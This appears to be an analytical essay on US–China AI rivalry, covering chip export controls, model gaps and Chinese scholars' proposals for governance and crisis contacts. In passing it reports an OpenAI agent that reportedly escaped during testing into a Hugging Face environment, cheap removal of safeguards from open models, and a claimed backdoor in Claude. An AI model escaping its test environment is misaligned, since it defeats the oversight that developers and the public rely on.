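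The American lead in models is also short. In April 2026 Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. Cai notes that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that attracted great attention in the United States, trails the strongest closed American models according to its own technical report.

The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee argue that nobody can now assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cite a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is nearly six, so this is weak evidence that the gap has closed. The better reason for concern is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Zhipu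 is also on the Entity List, which can limit what the company buys from the United States but does not stop it from giving a model away.

Chips are therefore separating into two systems faster than models are, probably because chips are harder to copy. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, and a country needs years to build the factories that would replace it, whereas a model is a file that can be copied easily. Cai similarly argues that model capability spreads readily while chips and computing power remain scarce.

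Governments could still force a split between US and Chinese models. Cai thinks Washington could impose a de facto ban through procurement rules, the Entity List and the threat of legal liability. The House chairs cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

### The case for buying time

American supporters of the controls can argue that a delay is worthwhile while the United States stays ahead, even if China eventually makes good chips. In Cai's account, Anthropic supports strict chip controls because it puts the American lead before short-term revenue. Nvidia wants to control only the most advanced products, because Chinese companies that cannot buy its chips will develop their own.

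The difference in spending gives the supporters a serious argument. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition were only about computing power and a race to general AI.

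Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. The controls cannot be responsible for the whole lag, because Chinese AI companies are also short of money. Delaying Chinese AI now could justify helping to create a stronger competitor in chips if the next few years decide who leads in AI, but probably not if the rivalry lasts for decades.

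Li Yan and Fan Xiaoying, analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argued in China-US Focus in June 2025 that American advantages were no longer secure and that the important question was who could lead sustainably. A year later, in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) warned that Mythos might intensify geopolitical competition. Zhipu's quick progress after Mythos supports the claim that an American lead is insecure, but it is not evidence that China can lead, because Zhipu was catching up with something an American company had already built.

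### Competition for everyone else

Di thinks the rest of the world will decide the contest. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and Di expects the country whose AI gains most from their data and money to improve faster. So Di wants the Chinese state to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, taking a loss if necessary. The proposal covers driverless cars, household robots and even military systems.

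It is unclear whether free models bring their developers data or money. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS. Chinese developers may be trying to change this, since the House chairs report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The chip shortage also hinders Di's plan. Huawei cannot expand abroad in the short term, according to SETN, so most countries that adopt Chinese models will probably have to run them on American chips for now. The United States wants to sell these countries its chips and models together, but it has just made the chips harder to buy in five of them. A company in Indonesia or Brazil might well run a free Chinese model on whatever American hardware it can get, which would put it in both of Feng's ecosystems.

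## Whether the two countries can cooperate while they compete

The United States and China could build separate chip industries and still agree on how to use AI, just as rivals with separate arsenals have signed arms control treaties. Most of Feng's writing on international rules for AI is co-authored, and the three main texts differ in how much agreement they predict. Only the 2023 SIIS report includes advice for China.

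### What Feng and co-authors expect

Lu and colleagues argue in the 2023 report that governments find it harder to agree on rules with one another than to make them at home, because their interests conflict and their cultures and values differ. They put much of the blame on the West. In their account, the United States sets standards with its allies in "small circles" and then promotes them as global ones. Developing countries have little say, partly because their AI industries are behind and partly because their governments have not tried hard enough to take part.

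Lu and colleagues want the United Nations to be the main forum. 193 states had already backed the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and Secretary-General António Guterres had backed an AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They advise China to work through the UN, speak for developing countries, help those countries build AI industries and encourage Chinese companies to join international talks. They also want China to set up a dialogue with the United States on AI safety and stability.

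They are suspicious of Western summits but see some value in them. They complain that the organisers of a February 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague did not invite Russia. Yet they cite the summit's statement as a sign that rule-making is worthwhile, since more than 60 countries signed it, including the United States and China. They also suspected that Britain wanted its planned AI safety summit to strengthen British and American leadership. Britain may well have had that motive, but a few months later China and the United States still both signed that summit's declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

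In their 2024 article, Feng, Xue and Ma explain why countries regulate AI differently. Governments have little direct influence over research and industry, which require specialist knowledge, so they act mainly through regulation. But passing a law takes much longer than developing a new model. A government that regulates early may hold back its industry, while one that waits lets dangers build up, so each has to choose its priority. According to the article, the United States prioritizes power, the European Union, Britain and India prioritize safety, and China, Japan and Russia prioritize development.

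Feng, Xue and Ma think these choices soon become hard to reverse. No authority stands above states, which international relations scholars call anarchy, so each government tries to turn its own rules into international ones. Regulation then becomes a way to gain power. They expect rival systems to coexist for a long time and compete more and more fiercely. They allow for some dialogue and cooperation, but they don't name a body that could overcome the rivalry, and they don't offer China any advice.

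The article's own examples make the outlook seem less bleak. Japan is an American ally but regulates AI in much the same spirit as China, so a country's approach to regulation does not determine whom it can work with. Britain had a fairly relaxed policy in 2022 but began to put safety first under Rishi Sunak, who became prime minister that October. Governments can apparently change course more easily than the article suggests.

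Feng and Zhang (2026) are more hopeful, because they look at organisations that can act without a general agreement between governments. These organisations bring rivals together, write standards, and run training and pilot projects. For example, two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish a standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies adopt it voluntarily, since following one standard costs less than following several and reassures customers. An American company and a Chinese one could both follow it even if their governments were not talking to each other. But such a standard would not help much with military AI, where the rivalry is most dangerous.

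Feng and Zhang list three obstacles: international organisations have weak enforcement powers, their members' interests diverge, and developed countries hold most of the resources. They also observe that the G7, whose members are mainly developed countries, coordinates policy more easily than the broader G20. This is a serious problem for US–China cooperation because China is not in the G7, and agreement is slower in the organisations that both countries belong to. Feng and Zhang call for more binding decisions and a larger role for developing countries, but do not say how China should bring this about.

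They also rely heavily on the neutrality of international organisations, which rivals may not accept. In 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, some people in American policy circles saw it as China's response to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative. That reaction is closer to what Feng, Xue and Ma predicted.

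At the Shanghai Forum in April 2026, Feng said that the Chinese, American and European systems of governance were advancing in parallel "without substantive convergence", that progress at the UN remained slow, and that institutions lagged far behind the technology. This seems broadly right, though Europe has moved a little. Yu Nanping and Shu Zhongsheng, writing in the same journal issue as Feng and Zhang, report that the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 until at least December 2027. The delay brings Europe closer to the lighter American approach for a while, but the Commission proposed it because standards and regulators were not ready.

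In any case, the United States and China do not need similar laws in order to cooperate on a particular danger.

### The official talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to set up government talks on AI. Officials held the first meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (Qi Haotian, *Beyond Dualism*, 2025). Lu and colleagues had recommended this kind of bilateral dialogue a year earlier. But more than two years later, Xiao wrote that the two governments had not held another official conversation about AI. The presidents made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons during this gap, in November 2024.

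When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. The talks had not begun when Xiao's article appeared on 31 August, and China had not publicly set out an agenda or specific aims. The Shenzhen agreement on military AI followed in November. Like the nuclear statement, it was an agreement between leaders, so it is weak evidence that officials can keep up regular talks.

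The two countries have reached narrow agreements while their wider rules remain far apart, which is consistent with what Feng and various co-authors expected. However, almost any outcome short of a general settlement or a complete refusal to talk would have fit their expectations. Other Chinese scholars make claims that events could more easily contradict.

### Shared interests as a restraint

Cai (2025), in *Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?*, asks whether AI makes war between the two countries more likely. The Thucydides Trap is the theory that a rising power frightens the leading one until they fight. Cai accepts that AI adds to the danger. A lead in AI can grow quickly, and each country fears that it will soon lose its chance to get ahead or catch up. Civilian systems can also be put to military use, and neither country can reliably measure what the other's models can do.

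Cai nevertheless thinks that economic dependence, shared risks and international technical communities restrain the rivalry. Cai calls the result symbiotic competition, in which the two countries still compete hard but their need for a shared system limits what either can do.

The economic argument begins with the chip supply chain, which neither country can break without harming itself. American companies lead in chip design, a Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce the chips, and China is the largest market. But the two countries do not depend on each other equally. Cai cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14%. Cai also cites research on how states that control key points in a network can use them as weapons, as they do with export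 controls.

Cai's advice that China develop its own chips and models, so that it depends less on others, weakens this argument further. It may be good advice, but the better it works, the less China has to lose from a break with the United States. If the two countries could separate their chip industries at a bearable cost, the economic part of Cai's case would largely fail.

The argument from shared risks is stronger. Neither country can protect itself alone from AI-generated fakes, automated cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. Cai adds that one country's safety work can also benefit its rival, which has less to fear from foreign models that are well tested and easy to control. Both countries' signatures at the British summit support this. But the same dangers existed throughout the two years without official talks, so a common risk does not guarantee that governments will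 discuss it.

Technical communities are Cai's third restraint. Researchers who read the same papers, use the same open-source code and run the same tests have a more accurate idea of what the other country can do, so they are less likely to panic. Xiao mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into an environment of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. An open-source model from Zhipu helped contain it.

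That is a good example of the benefits of open models, but people can download a model without talking to its developers. Xiao also reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to deal with each other directly. Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database reported what it described as a backdoor. If such bans spread and researchers stop meeting, this restraint will weaken too.

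Cai is more hopeful than Feng, but mainly that the two countries can avoid war. The talks have stopped and started, but this does not refute Cai, because two countries can stay at peace for decades without agreeing on any rules for AI.

### Which risks the two countries can manage together

Qi argues that whether the two countries cooperate or compete over a use of AI depends on how much harm it could cause and how easily people can identify the danger beforehand. Engineers can often find a faulty algorithm or a data leak by testing, but they are much less likely to foresee problems that develop slowly or arise when several complex systems interact. Combining the two factors gives four kinds of relationship, shown here with Qi's examples.

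| | Danger easy to identify | Danger hard to identify |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | Joint prevention (AI and nuclear weapons) | Race or confrontation (autonomous weapons, AI-driven cyberattacks) |
| **Low risk** | Joint development (smart factories) | Cautious separation (AI's use of electricity) |

With nuclear weapons, for example, an AI error could cause a catastrophe, so the risk is high, and Qi treats the danger as easy to identify. The scheme therefore predicts that even rivals who distrust each other will work together to prevent an accident, though they will not develop the technology together. They might share information, keep senior officials in contact and agree on emergency procedures. Qi points to the presidents' 2024 statement and to experts' discussion of a hotline like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

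The scheme predicts a race if the danger is hard to identify and the other conditions stay the same. An autonomous weapon, for example, may behave well in tests but fail when it meets an enemy's systems in battle. Neither country can be sure what the other's weapons will do or how well the other controls them, so each builds up its own.

Qi explains why the nuclear danger is serious but says very little about why it is easy to identify. Much of it looks hard to identify by Qi's own criteria, since Qi lists systems that help people make decisions among the difficult cases. An analyst could resolve this by separating the launch decision, where the danger is obvious, from AI's less direct influence on warnings and advice, which is harder to trace. The scheme would then predict agreement on the launch decision and rivalry over the rest, which matches the narrow wording of the 2024 statement.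 But if an analyst can redraw the categories after seeing the result, the scheme predicts little.

The Shenzhen agreement is a better test of Qi's scheme, because Qi expects a race in conventional weapons. For now the agreement is too vague to count against the scheme. If the two countries turn it into detailed rules and follow them while the dangers remain hard to identify, that will be strong evidence against the scheme.

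Even so, Qi's account is more useful than Feng's for deciding what to discuss. Qi says a relationship can change as knowledge improves, so better testing methods could turn a race into joint prevention. That is a reason to begin with testing, before trying to limit the weapons themselves. Qi also warns that countries may disagree about how serious a risk is, in which case one side may want to cooperate while the other prefers to protect itself. For instance, China and the European Union treat data security as a high risk, while the United States regulates it more loosely.

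### Starting with practical steps

Lu Chuanying, first author of the 2023 report, and Cai Yue proposed in 2025 that the two countries cooperate in different ways in different fields. *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (Zhao, 2026) takes a similar approach. Zhao, who teaches at Fudan University, separates basic research, commercial uses and sensitive military uses, and wants dialogue to be gradual and "modular". This way, a dispute over one subject need not stop work on another. Zhao suggests talks on nuclear command and on biosecurity, and thinks the two countries could jointly provide AI resources to developing countries.

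Events in November 2026 give this approach some support. The United States tightened its chip controls that month, but the dispute over chips did not stop the presidents from reaching the Shenzhen agreement on military AI. If one government broke off all the talks because of a dispute in a single field, that would count against Zhao, and against Lu and Cai Yue.

Xiao, of Tsinghua University, offers the most detailed plan. It divides the risks of advanced AI into three groups, taken from the *International AI Safety Report*:

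- **Misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors.** Xiao sees the best chance of early progress here. The governments could agree on kinds of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and draw up a voluntary list of unacceptable activities.
- **Failures of advanced systems.** A joint technical group could meet regularly to compare ways of testing models before release and reporting incidents.
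- **Wider effects on society.** Protecting children and helping workers whose jobs change may be the least sensitive subjects politically.

Xiao is more hopeful than Feng because both governments now treat AI safety as a strategic issue. The Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026, and Xi made safety one of the four main themes of the July keynote in Shanghai. But a government worried about security may well see the other country as part of the threat. Xiao notes that the United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds.

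The cyber proposals may also be harder to agree on than Xiao suggests. Governments carry out cyberattacks, as criminals do, and a list of forbidden targets would mean little unless it applied to governments too. Each country would then have to give up some of its own options, and would find it hard to check whether the other had done the same. Testing methods look like an easier place to start, provided neither side has to reveal its most sensitive models.

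Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political and advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The November agreement suggests that presidents can sometimes make progress without such restraint. Officials and researchers may need that restraint more, because they have less authority to ignore a dispute. Xiao worries that researchers who join honest technical discussions could find it harder to travel or work with foreign colleagues afterwards.

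Xiao's most practical suggestion is for agencies in each country to name an emergency contact for AI incidents. A malfunctioning system could look like a deliberate attack, and the other government might have very little time to find out which it was. Naming contacts would be inexpensive and would require neither country to change its laws. But the people who understand the system would often work for a company, while the government would have the power to respond, so the contacts would need a quick way to reach the company's engineers.

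Xiao hopes such contacts would grow into a fuller system for handling crises. The history of the talks is not encouraging, because the Geneva meeting was also supposed to be a first step. If the governments name contacts but don't use them in a serious incident, the case for starting small will look much weaker.
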